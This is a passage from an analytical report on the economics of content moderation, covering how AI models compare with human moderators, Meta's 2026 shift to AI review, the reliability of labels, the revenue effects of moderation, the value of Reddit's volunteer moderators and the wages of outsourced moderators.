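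Suppose the tool labels 10,000 posts and makes 800 mistakes under each version of the policy, 600 of them on the same posts. The two sets of labels then differ on 400 posts, and people fix those. The company pays for 400 human labels instead of 10,000, but the 600 shared mistakes remain because no one reviews the posts where the labels match. The smaller model will learn those mistakes as correct answers. If engineers build the test set the same way, it will contain such mistakes too, which is why CoPE's tie on the public examples is better evidence than its lead on the internal ones.

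Training a model to imitate another can still improve it. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as moderators, compares Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to imitate a reasoning model. The original flagged nearly everything. The trained version was much more balanced, and its confidence better predicted whether it was right.

### Models against human moderators

In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers work at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos, so nobody was deciding what to remove. Reviewers and models watched at most the first minute of each video and judged whether it involved drugs, alcohol or tobacco, whether it involved death, injury or war, and whether it was children's content. The models answered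 yes-or-no questions without any training on the task.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost of 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

Human review cost about 65 cents a video, and the cheaper of these two models cost about 2 cents. Newer models have since outperformed all six, so the gap in accuracy has probably narrowed. The human score may also be too high, because a senior colleague set it by checking a sample of finished reviews, and people are more likely to accept an answer they have already seen. Every model labeled a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two also gave that label to a lawn care company's "grass dealer" video. But all six correctly labeled a clip about Dexter, a fictional serial killer, as involving death, which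 the human reviewer missed.

The sample also makes the models look closer to human reviewers than they would be on a real platform, because more than half of its videos were risky. By these figures, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite wrongly flagged about 17% of the safe videos, and the reviewers about 2%. If only 100 of 10,000 videos were risky, the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 1,700, while the reviewers would correctly flag 97 and wrongly flag about 240. Ordinary videos are presumably easier to clear than the safe ones in this sample, so in practice both would wrongly flag fewer.

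Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by using a representative day of tweets. The models they tested did worst in non-European languages. Because software was better at ranking tweets than at judging them, they also simulated a system in which a classifier ranks tweets and three people review each of the top ones. Each reviewer checks 100 tweets an hour and, for English, earns $20 an hour. With one hateful tweet in every 22 reviewed, finding each one costs about $13, compared with about $207 if the tweets were chosen at random. The human decisions are worth paying for here even if nobody trains a model on them.

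In the simulation, the number of moderators Twitter had reported could prevent only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost around 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. A large reduction required roughly 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic. The simulation treats the reviewers' majority decision as correct, so it can't show how many mistakes the moderators would make.

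### Meta's switch in 2026

In May 2025, Meta claimed only that language models had begun to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026, it announced that it would use AI more widely and reduce the role of vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as an example of these vendors.

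By late June, language models had replaced about half of the year's human review requests at Meta, people familiar with the plans told the Financial Times, whose report 凤凰网 summarized. The figure covers only cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, so it leaves out the many posts that older software was already handling alone. Meta planned to cut human review by more than 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. That target was for review work, although the headline of Hutchinson's report applies it to staff. The plans covered ads as well as posts.

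The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta had been using Google's Gemini, then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A company that switches models can keep its archive of decisions and use it to train or check the next model.

Meta reported in March that, in its first tests, one AI system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta later said that, on average, its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, in a statement reproduced in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The early results presumably came from the areas where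 AI helped most.

Percentages like these mean little without a starting point. If reviewers had correctly removed 1,000 posts and wrongly removed 100, the AI would have correctly removed 1,100 and wrongly removed 87, and precision would rise from 91% to 93%. Meta's statement doesn't include the numbers behind the percentages, the mix of languages or the kinds of posts in the tests.

Employees gave the Guardian a much worse account in November, saying that the systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts that broke no rule, and that users now found it harder to get mistakes fixed. Some review teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the passage Heer quotes. An insider in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also said there was too little oversight for such a quick change. Meta disputes the criticism. Its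 employees are anonymous, and they are likely to hear about the AI's failures but not about the posts it got right.

Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 on English posts and 10 on posts in other languages. If the AI makes 72 mistakes in English and 15 in the other languages, its total of 87 is 13% lower, but people who post in other languages see 50% more mistakes. Meta could settle the question by publishing its results for each language.

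### Whose answers counted as correct

Counting a model's mistakes requires first deciding which answers are right. Meta compares its AI systems with its "most experienced reviewers" before using them, so those reviewers probably also supplied the reference labels for the 13% and 10% figures, though the company hasn't confirmed this. If they did, "fewer mistakes than humans" means that the AI's decisions matched theirs more often than ordinary reviewers' decisions did. That would be a real improvement but not a surprising one, because ordinary reviewers often have only seconds for each post, while the AI was trained partly on appeals, where someone had already rechecked the first decision.

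A test that treats senior reviewers' labels as correct can't show that a model is better than those reviewers, because every time the model is right and they are wrong, that counts as a mistake. If they mislabel five posts in every 100, a perfect model will score 95%, and a model that has learned to repeat their errors could score 100%. The risk of rewarding repeated errors is greatest when the same people label both the training data and the test data.

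Academic researchers have the same difficulty, though they usually describe how they dealt with it. Tonneau and colleagues paid 36 native or near-native speakers between $5 and $24 an hour, took the majority answer for each tweet, and had the study's first author review every tweet that at least one of them had called hateful. GPT-5.1's measured errors therefore depend partly on how one researcher interpreted Twitter's policy. This standard took 1.6 million human labels to produce, and it may well be the best available.

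### Labels as a measuring instrument

Platforms also use labels to estimate how much rule-breaking content people see, which is useful even if no model is trained on the labels. Meta has reviewers label the content in a sample of views, then reports the share of views that were of rule-breaking content, which it calls prevalence.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in the review process, which altered how people labeled the samples. Users may have seen no more of this content than before.

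The arithmetic is simple:

measured share = (true share × proportion of violations that reviewers recognize) + (share of acceptable views × proportion that reviewers mislabel as violations)

If the true share was 0.10% all along, reviewers who recognized 65% of violations and never mislabeled acceptable views would have reported 0.065%. Once training taught them to recognize every violation, they would report 0.10%. The same rise would appear if the true share was 0.065% and the reviewers had started labeling 35 of every 100,000 acceptable views as violations. Meta could distinguish these two explanations by having its best reviewers recheck the old and new samples.

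In the same report, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%. Meta may be right to credit its detection software, but the figure comes from the same sort of labels, and outsiders can't check whether the videos or the reviewers changed. The company's estimate that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content has the same weakness on a larger scale, since an error of one in 100,000 across 200 billion posts would be 2 million posts.

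Meta plans to use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. This would allow larger samples, but if the measuring model misses the same violations as the model that removes them, those violations will stay online and go uncounted. A random sample that people label independently would guard against this.

### When moderators disagree

Tests and measurements both assume that each post has a right answer. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied how often Reddit's moderators reverse one another, using 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 subreddits that publish their logs. Most of these communities were political or otherwise contentious. About one in seven cases was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators, human or bot, had taken opposite actions on the same item.

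Few of these disputes were between people. In 87% of them, a bot acted first and a person last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot took down a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" were on its list for a banned topic. Disputes that began and ended with a human moderator made up about 8% of the total, or roughly 1% of all cases. Moderators certainly disagree more often than this, because a second person seldom looks at a decision. The audits that Koshy and colleagues cite found far more disagreement.

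When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting beginners. It could also reflect rank, since senior moderators on Reddit can remove junior ones, who may therefore prefer not to overrule them.

The researchers then gave six language models each comment, along with the subreddit's description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove it. They scored the answers with macro-F1, the average of the F1 for approvals and the F1 for removals. Random guessing gives about 0.5. The best model scored 0.61 on cases that people had handled without dispute, 0.59 where people had corrected bots, and 0.51 where people disagreed with each other. Newer models might do better, but some of the difficulty comes from the data. Almost 40% of the comments were in the logs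 because moderators were dealing with an entire thread, which nobody could tell from one comment. The answer treated as correct was also just the last action anyone took on the comment.

When violations are rare, a simple agreement percentage hides a lot of disagreement. Suppose two moderators review the same 100 posts and each removes 10. If both remove the same five posts and both keep the same 85, they agree on 90% of the posts, but each removed only half of the posts the other removed.

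Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both moderators removed 10% of posts at random, they would both remove 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both keep 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% without reading anything. Kappa is therefore:

(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A low value partly reflects how rare removals are. If the two had each removed half of the posts and still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80.

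Annotators who worked for Tonneau and colleagues agreed on more than 97% of their labels for scams, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, averaged only 0.25 across the eight languages. For adult content, where raw agreement was also above 97%, kappa averaged 0.71. When the annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, kappa was 0.50 overall, with averages ranging from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish.

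Collecting more labels on a post will correct one moderator's careless mistake, because other people will probably get it right, but it won't settle whether an insult between friends should count as harassment. If half of a company's moderators would remove such posts, the thousandth label only makes the estimate of that share slightly more precise. The company then needs someone with authority to rewrite the rule, and the most useful part of the moderators' work is having shown where the current one is unclear.

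### Which labels keep their value

Human labels for a new rule are most useful at the start, when they show that two people read its wording differently. CoPE's developers needed human labels mainly for posts whose label changed when the rule was reworded. Once the wording is stable, a model can handle most ordinary cases, and further labels quickly become less useful. But violations of the rule will keep changing, so some labels will always add new information.

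Labels in less common languages also remain valuable, because models did worse outside English in the comparison by Levi and colleagues, and Meta's employees report the same problem. Meta's statement that its AI works in languages spoken by 98% of people online describes coverage, not accuracy in each language. A few thousand labels in a less common language could help a great deal, but platforms may not buy them because fewer users means less revenue.

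Labels from appeals also keep their value, and they often come with an explanation from the user who posted. The user gets a decision, which is worth having even if the software learns nothing from it. But a company that makes appeals harder to reach will get fewer of these labels just when its AI is making more of the decisions.

Test sets may need the most human labels. In *Safety-Flag*, two small models of similar size, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, had macro-F1 scores of 0.824 and 0.443. Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, had a competitive overall score but missed nearly a fifth of the harmful content. A company choosing between these models can't discover these differences without human labels to check their answers against.

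To measure a recall of about 80% to within three percentage points, engineers need roughly 680 known violations. If they draw posts at random and only 0.29% are hateful, people must label about 235,000 posts to find that many. Tonneau and colleagues had 45,000 English tweets labeled and found 114 hateful ones. Test labels also go out of date as slang changes. Companies can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from high-scoring posts and correcting for the uneven sampling statistically, but they still need labels for some posts that the software scores as harmless.

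Another human label on an obvious English-language violation of a settled rule adds very little to training, because the model probably already gives the right answer. If a model can label a video as well as a person for two cents, a company has no reason to pay a person 65 cents to do it.

That low price applies only to the next label. If Meta's models learned from years of reviewers' decisions, those decisions helped make new labels cheap. In that case, moderators' past work was valuable but gives them little bargaining power now, because the company already has it.

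## What moderation earns or saves for companies

Moderation can benefit a company financially in four ways. It can keep users and advertisers from leaving. It can prevent fines and bans. The company can save money by getting the work from volunteers or from people who charge little. It can also use moderators' decisions to train models that make later moderation cheaper, or to improve data that it sells.

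A company needs to store moderators' decisions only if it wants to use them as data or to train models. A platform could delete its labels every night and still keep the advertisers that its moderators had reassured. Showing that moderation is profitable therefore does not show that the labels contribute to the profit.

How much moderation earns or saves also depends on what it is compared with. TikTok would probably collapse without any moderation, but that doesn't mean moderation earns all of TikTok's revenue, since the company would probably collapse without electricity too. Companies usually choose between somewhat more and somewhat less moderation, and researchers can test the effects of that choice.

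### Users, advertisers and the price of an ad

A platform that lives on advertising earns roughly:

ad revenue = users × ads each user sees × price per ad

Moderation can change how many people use a platform, how many ads they see and how much advertisers pay per ad. Removing abuse may keep targeted users on the platform, but it may also shorten the visits of users who enjoy hostile arguments. Advertisers may pay more to appear next to harmless posts. If a million users each see 20 ads a day, at $5 per thousand ads, the platform earns $100,000 a day. If stricter moderation cuts the number of ads they see by 10%, revenue falls to $90,000 at the same price, and the price would have to rise by about 11% to make up the loss.

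Madio and Quinn (2024) built an economic model of this trade-off. It focuses on "unsafe" content, which the University of Padova's *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* describes as content that may be legal but could embarrass a company whose ad appears beside it. They also examine how taxes and competition between platforms can distort how much a platform chooses to moderate. In an earlier model by Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, better moderation technology benefits a platform that charges subscriptions but doesn't necessarily benefit one that sells ads. In models like these, whether moderation is profitable depends on what users and advertisers want, and finding that out requires an experiment.

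In *The economics of content moderation*, Jiménez-Durán reported randomly chosen hateful tweets to Twitter, which made the company more likely to act on them. Some of the tweets were replies to other users, often attacks. The users they targeted went on to spend 13 more minutes per week on Twitter, a 13% increase, according to ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022). Jiménez-Durán found no sign that the users who posted the hateful tweets spent less time on Twitter.

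A companion experiment changed how much content people thought platforms removed, but this didn't affect their willingness to take a break from social media. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022), Jiménez-Durán concludes that moderation "marginally increases advertising revenue". That seems about right, though the revenue increase is inferred from the extra time people spent, and only those who had been attacked spent more time.

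### What toxic posts bring in

A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2022) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For two weeks, the extension only recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group without notifying them. It hid any post, comment or reply that a model predicted at least three in ten people would find toxic, for instance because it was rude or disrespectful.

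People with the cleaner feeds spent 1.3 fewer minutes per day on Facebook (a 9.2% drop) and 0.6 fewer on YouTube (6.8%). Time on Twitter didn't clearly change. The number of ads fell by 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. On Facebook, ads fell by more than time did, probably because ads appear between posts in the feed and people scrolled through fewer posts. The count includes ads that the extension hid, so the hiding can't explain the drop.

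The lost revenue was small. Facebook showed each person about 2.3 fewer ads a day. At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand ads, that comes to 1.5 cents a day, or $5.64 a year. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that the two platforms together lost $440 over the experiment. Even a few dollars per user would add up for a company with billions of users, but this was a single study of heavy desktop users, so its figures can't safely be extrapolated to Facebook's whole audience.

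A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people helps explain the result. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing extra for it. Some evidence also suggested that participants would want more money to read hateful posts than neutral ones. People can dislike a post and still want to read the argument in its comments, and the platform earns money from the visit whether or not they like the post.

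This experiment is the best evidence against the idea that moderation pays for itself, but it tested much stricter moderation than platforms practice. The extension hid about 7% of the content that people would have seen, while Meta removes under 1% of what people post. Much of the hidden content was presumably rude but within the rules, so the results are better evidence of what companies would lose by tightening their rules than of what they gain by enforcing them.

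The experiment also hid toxic content from only one person's feed at a time. If a platform did this for everyone, some people who had left because of abuse might return. Others might write less toxic content themselves, since participants' posts and comments were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. But participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on sites where the extension hid nothing, mostly other social media such as Reddit, so a platform that is stricter than its rivals could lose visitors to them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026 and still concluded that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and keeping people engaged.

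The two experiments may be compatible. Bocconi University's *Toxicity Threshold* suggests that the profitable strategy might be to allow some toxic content and let users see the platform punish some of it, though the article describes this as a guess. It also notes that SixDegrees.com, an early social network, had rules much like today's in 1998, long before advertisers boycotted platforms. Its founders evidently thought a site needed rules, even if nobody had measured what the rules were worth.

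Neither experiment could measure how advertisers would respond, and a large response could outweigh the other effects. To make up for showing 27% fewer ads, Facebook would have to charge about 37% more per ad. The closest thing to a test is Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. GroupM, the world's largest buyer of advertising space, labeled the platform "high risk", and many brands paused or stopped their ads. The price of a thousand ads on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024.

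Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues take this as a hint that advertisers don't react very strongly. A 61% drop seems large enough to matter to a company, even if it lasted only a year. But Musk changed a great deal besides moderation, so this case can't show that the absence of moderators caused the drop or that advertisers' indifference caused the recovery.

### Fines against revenue

Moderation would clearly save a company money if the fines it prevented were larger than the revenue it gave up. In some of Meta's own calculations that have become public, the lost revenue was larger than the fines. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described these calculations in an investigation of scam advertising, which the Pulitzer Prizes reproduce among their winning entries. The documents concern ads rather than users' posts, but the revenue from breaking the rules is easiest to see in ads.

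In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to one document's estimate, scam ads with "higher legal risk" earned $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost.

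The company banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. When they were less certain, it charged likely scammers more for their ads. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take any action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion.

Meta sold over $18 billion of advertising in China in 2024, and about 19% of it was for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut this share to 9% within half a year. If no legitimate ads had replaced the banned ones, the cut would have cost Meta about $1.8 billion a year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%.

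Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to give one. He also said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit, and that the China team was always temporary. User reports of scam ads, he said, had fallen by 58% in 18 months. But Meta has told investors that its efforts against illicit ads "adversely affect our revenue".

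Ordinary users' reports seem to have mattered even less to Meta. In 2023, its safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. If reviewers had to read ten reports to find each valid one, and each report cost 65 cents to review, as a video did in Levi and colleagues' comparison, reviewing them all would have cost about $34 million a year. Meta could easily have afforded this, so it presumably didn't expect the reviews to earn or save that much.

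Fear of regulators did change Meta's behavior in some countries. A strategy that executives presented to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024 concentrated enforcement on countries where Meta expected regulators to act soon. Moderation was therefore worth paying for where governments were a serious threat. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which for Meta in 2024 would have been over $9 billion, more than it earned in a year from the most obvious scam ads. The prospect of such a fine would make removing those ads more profitable than running them, but only if Meta thought the fine was likely.

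### What Reddit's volunteers would cost to replace

The savings from unpaid work are easier to estimate, because the same kind of work has a market price. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) uses private moderator logs collected from 126 Reddit communities. Excluding bots, the logs covered over 800,000 actions by more than 900 people, over an average of 142 days per community.

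The logs record when a moderator finished each action, but not how long it took. The researchers therefore measured the time since the same moderator's previous action. If someone removes a comment at 9:00:00, approves another 20 seconds later and bans a user 30 seconds after that, the approval counts as 20 seconds of work and the ban as 30. The researchers assumed that a gap of more than 60 seconds meant the moderator had taken a break. For the first action after a break, they used that moderator's median time for that type of action. They also tried cutoffs of 30, 90 and 120 seconds, and chose 60 because the typical gap hardly changed with longer cutoffs.

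By this measure, the moderators in the sample worked a total of 1,023 minutes a day. The median moderator worked 10 seconds a day, while the busiest tenth worked between 3 and 40 minutes each and accounted for 68% of the total.

Li and colleagues estimated the total for Reddit as a whole using comments that moderators mark with a badge to show that they are speaking officially. These comments are visible without the logs. Within the sample, moderators who left 1% more of them spent about 0.8% more time moderating. The researchers fitted a regression that combined the number of badged comments with other public information, such as how many posts a community gets each day, and allowed the relationship to vary between communities. They then applied it to all 21,522 moderators who had left at least one badged comment between November 2020 and January 2021, and estimated that these moderators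 worked a total of 466 hours a day.

For the price, they looked up 160 people who offered moderation services on UpWork, a website for freelancers. The median rate was $20 an hour among those in the US, $10 among all of them and $6 among those in the Philippines. At the US rate, a year of volunteer moderation is worth:

466 hours × 365 days × $20 = $3,401,800

Reddit's revenue in 2019 was $120 million, so this is a little under 3% of it. The other rates give lower values:

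| Hourly rate | Value of a year's work | Share of 2019 revenue | Per active moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 (US median) | $3.4 million | 2.8% | $158 |
| $10 (median of all 160) | $1.7 million | 1.4% | $79 |
| $6 (Philippines median) | $1.0 million | 0.9% | $47 |

Companies can also save money by hiring abroad. In the table, the same hours cost $2.4 million less in the Philippines than in the US, although the work and its benefit to the platform are the same.

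Few moderators would be owed close to the average of $158, which corresponds to about eight hours of work a year. At the US rate, someone who moderates for 40 minutes a day would be owed nearly $4,900 a year. Someone who moderates for three minutes a day would be owed $365, which is more than most moderators would get.

Li and colleagues call 466 hours a minimum because the logs leave out messages, discussions and time spent writing bots, and the estimate doesn't cover private communities. The 60-second cutoff also undercounts the time spent on the hardest decisions. If a moderator reads a long thread for ten minutes before removing one comment, the estimate counts only the time a typical removal takes.

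The figure is a minimum only in that sense, because the estimate for the logged work could be too high. As a check, the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of moderators that were underrepresented in their sample. This produced a range of 359 to 611 hours a day, or $2.6 million to $4.5 million a year at $20 an hour.

The estimate is also a replacement cost, meaning what Reddit would pay other people to work the same hours. The actual cost could be higher, since newcomers would work more slowly in communities they didn't know and would need managers. It could also be lower, because Reddit might respond to a mass resignation by using more software or letting small communities die. The estimate doesn't measure profit, because the price of an hour's moderation doesn't depend on how much money the community makes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much ad revenue Reddit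 gains when a volunteer removes a harmful post.

Reddit's revenue over the four quarters to September 2026 was about $3.09 billion, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). If volunteer moderators still worked the same hours as in 2020, the cost of replacing them would have dropped from nearly 3% of revenue to about 0.1%, even though Reddit depended on them as much as ever. They probably work more hours now, but hardly the 26 times as many needed to keep that share constant.

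Ads brought in $2.92 billion of that revenue. If the volunteers' work raised ad revenue by 0.12%, it would have earned Reddit the $3.4 million needed to replace their 2020 hours. The true effect is very likely larger, given how unpleasant an unmoderated forum can become, but this is a judgment.

Platforms that can't rely on volunteers spend far more. TikTok's $2 billion for trust and safety in 2025 is nearly 600 times the estimate for Reddit's volunteers, though presumably only part of it pays for moderators. The spending suggests that TikTok expects to lose more than $2 billion without the whole operation, whether because advertisers or users leave or because regulators act. It doesn't measure how much moderators contribute to TikTok's earnings.

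### The price of a label

Labels made purely to train or test a model have a price. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, paid for labels while building a classifier for Singlish, a local form of English with words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) reports that workers received S$0.20 (about 15 US cents) per text and labeled roughly 80 texts in half an hour, which comes to about S$32 an hour.

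Three workers labeled each of 11,997 texts and were paid a combined S$0.60 per text, or about S$7,200 in total. All three agreed on whether a text was safe only 52.9% of the time. If GovTech had kept only the texts with unanimous labels, each usable text would have cost S$1.13 rather than S$0.60, though the workers would have earned no more.

Three language models labeled the 138,000 texts in GovTech's dataset, and GovTech used these human labels only to check the models' labels, not for training. Paying three people to label every text would have cost S$82,800. When all three workers agreed with each other and all three models did too, the workers' label matched the models' 94% of the time. That figure leaves out the harder texts, on which the workers or the models disagreed among themselves. Still, the project shows that by 2024 a small team could build a useful classifier for a local language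 while buying human labels for less than a tenth of its data.

The S$0.20 price, or 15 US cents, gives another way to value the work of Reddit's volunteers. People in the 126 communities made 5,645 approvals, removals and tags a day, which would be worth $847 at that price. At $20 an hour, all the logged work in the same communities comes to $341 a day. The label price gives the higher figure mainly because the volunteers work quickly. They averaged about nine seconds per action, while GovTech's workers took more than 20 seconds per text. Neither figure measures what Reddit earned from the decisions.

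Labels can save a company much more than they cost. Suppose a platform pays people 65 cents per video to label 100,000 videos, then uses the labels to train a model that judges the next million videos for two cents each. The labels cost $65,000, and the model saves the company $630,000 compared with human review. If moderators had to review the first 100,000 videos anyway, the labels cost nothing extra. The argument that moderation is data labor relies on savings like these.

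However, the calculation attributes the entire saving to the labels, which makes sense only if the company had no other way to get such a model. Suppose it could have given a general language model the written rules and no labels, and people would then have had to recheck 10% of the million videos, compared with 5% for the model trained on labels. The labels would have saved 50,000 human reviews, worth $32,500, which is half of what the labels cost. The labels could therefore be worth $630,000 or $32,500, depending on what the company would have done without them. The higher figure would have been closer to the truth before good language models existed.

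This uncertainty applies to the largest sum anyone has connected with automated moderation. Meta's switch should save it billions of dollars a year, according to the Financial Times, though The Decoder notes that Meta denies cost was the motive. If the figure is right, Meta must have been spending billions on human review. The new models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions, so some of the saving is probably due to those reviewers. To know how much, Meta would have to train the models without those decisions and see how many more posts people then had to review.

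### Selling the archive

Reddit also sells access to its archive, largely to companies that want text for AI. It reports this income under "other revenue", which consists primarily of data licensing, according to PPC Land's *Reddit hits $726m revenue as AI-powered ads drive 70% growth*. Other revenue was $36 million in the last quarter of 2025, $43 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $48 million in the third, when it made up 5.4% of total revenue. Other revenue for the four quarters to September 2026 was about $166 million, calculated by subtracting ad revenue from total revenue.

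This income is less secure than its growth suggests. Reddit (2026) reported that at the end of 2025 it had $143.7 million still to earn from contracts of more than a year, mainly for content licensing. It expected to receive $118.9 million of this in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027. Any further licensing income in 2027 would have to come from renewals or new customers.

AI companies are mostly buying what Reddit's users wrote. Moderators affect its quality by removing spam, keeping discussions on topic and, perhaps most of all, making communities pleasant enough that knowledgeable people keep answering questions. A buyer could delete spam itself, but it couldn't recreate answers that people never wrote because the forum had become too unpleasant. If moderation accounted for 2% of the licensing income, its contribution would equal the $3.4 million replacement cost. That 2% is only a break-even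 point, and the true share could be well above or below it.

Moderation can make an archive less useful to some buyers. When Foo and Khoo collected 8.9 million comments from Reddit and a Singaporean forum, very few were unsafe, partly because moderators often remove the worst ones. To get enough unsafe comments for their classifier, they had to search for threads on controversial topics or with offensive words. The same removals would help a company that wanted polite text for a chatbot.

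A direct test would be to train one model on the archive as it stands and another on the archive with the removed posts restored, then compare what customers would pay for each. This would still miss the answers that were never written. Licensing income also doesn't show that Reddit sells moderators' decisions themselves, since the logs of those decisions are normally private and the contracts are for content.

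### How strong the financial case is

The strongest evidence that moderation helps companies financially is that much of the labor is unpaid or low-paid. Reddit gets at least a few million dollars' worth of moderation a year for free, and would have to pay something to replace it. But this amount is small compared with Reddit's revenue, and Reddit would save just as much if it never trained a model on its moderators' work.

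Moderation probably earns companies the most by keeping users and advertisers, at least on platforms funded by ads, which would have little to sell without them. The evidence doesn't show that more moderation always brings in more money. Protecting people from attacks seems to help slightly, hiding everything rude seems to hurt, and Meta's documents show it earning billions from ads that its own rules forbid. Avoiding fines adds to the financial case for moderation only where regulators are willing to impose large ones.

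The argument that moderators build an asset depends on how much their labels reduce later costs. The potential savings are large, but the evidence for them is moderate at best. Moderators' past decisions probably saved companies a lot of money by training the older classifiers, and new labels probably save much less. Nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate either amount.

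## Pay, contracts and supervision

Outsourcing firms publish little about what they pay moderators, so most of the evidence comes from unions, former employees and leaked or recovered documents. The value of the moderators' labels is even harder to determine.

### Who has described the work

*Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), an investigation by the labor rights group Equidem, draws on interviews with 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. According to Altiorem's summary, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, the interviews took place in August–October 2024 and included 42 people who worked for Meta's contractors, 24 for ByteDance's and 17 for OpenAI's. Some interviewees labeled data but never moderated content, so the findings cover both jobs. UNI Global Union surveyed 206 moderators in addition to its interviews, but a union federation presumably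 reaches dissatisfied workers more easily than satisfied ones.

The questionnaire that Pidoux and colleagues ran with the African Content Moderators Union is close to being a survey of former Sama workers in Nairobi. Of the 66 respondents who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama.

Their map is much broader, covering 17 major firms across 43 African countries. But only ten of the firms have active operations in Africa, and many outsourcing firms also run call centers, so an office on the map may not do any content moderation. The map's headcounts are also unreliable. It lists 82,000 employees for Majorel Kenya, while *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) puts Majorel's workforce in all of Africa at just over 22,000. The 410,000 listed for Teleperformance Nigeria is probably a worldwide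 total.

### Wages in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya

Payslips and contracts are better evidence than recollections. TBIJ interviewed moderators in Bogotá, Colombia, who worked on TikTok for Teleperformance (*Behind TikTok's boom*, 2022). The Guardian saw contracts of Meta's moderators in Ghana, and its report appears in Graphic Online's *Facebook facing lawsuits in Ghana over impact of extreme content on moderators*. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped workers in Kenya recover contracts (*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, 2026). Perrigo saw payslips from Sama's work for OpenAI, and Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford research project that scores employers, checked what Sama pays its data labelers now.

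| Workers | Monthly base pay | With bonuses or allowances | Local comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok moderators, Colombia | 1.2 million pesos | 1.5 million | Base slightly above the minimum wage | TBIJ |
| Meta moderators, Ghana | 1,300 cedis (£64) | About 4,900 (£243) | Top figure well below the estimated cost of living in Accra | Graphic Online |
| Teleperformance moderators, Kenya | 30,000 and 36,000 shillings | Up to 20% more | National average is $590, or about 76,000 shillings | Tighanimine and colleagues |
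| Sama moderators, Kenya | 40,000 shillings | 60,000, plus up to 20% | As above | Tighanimine and colleagues |
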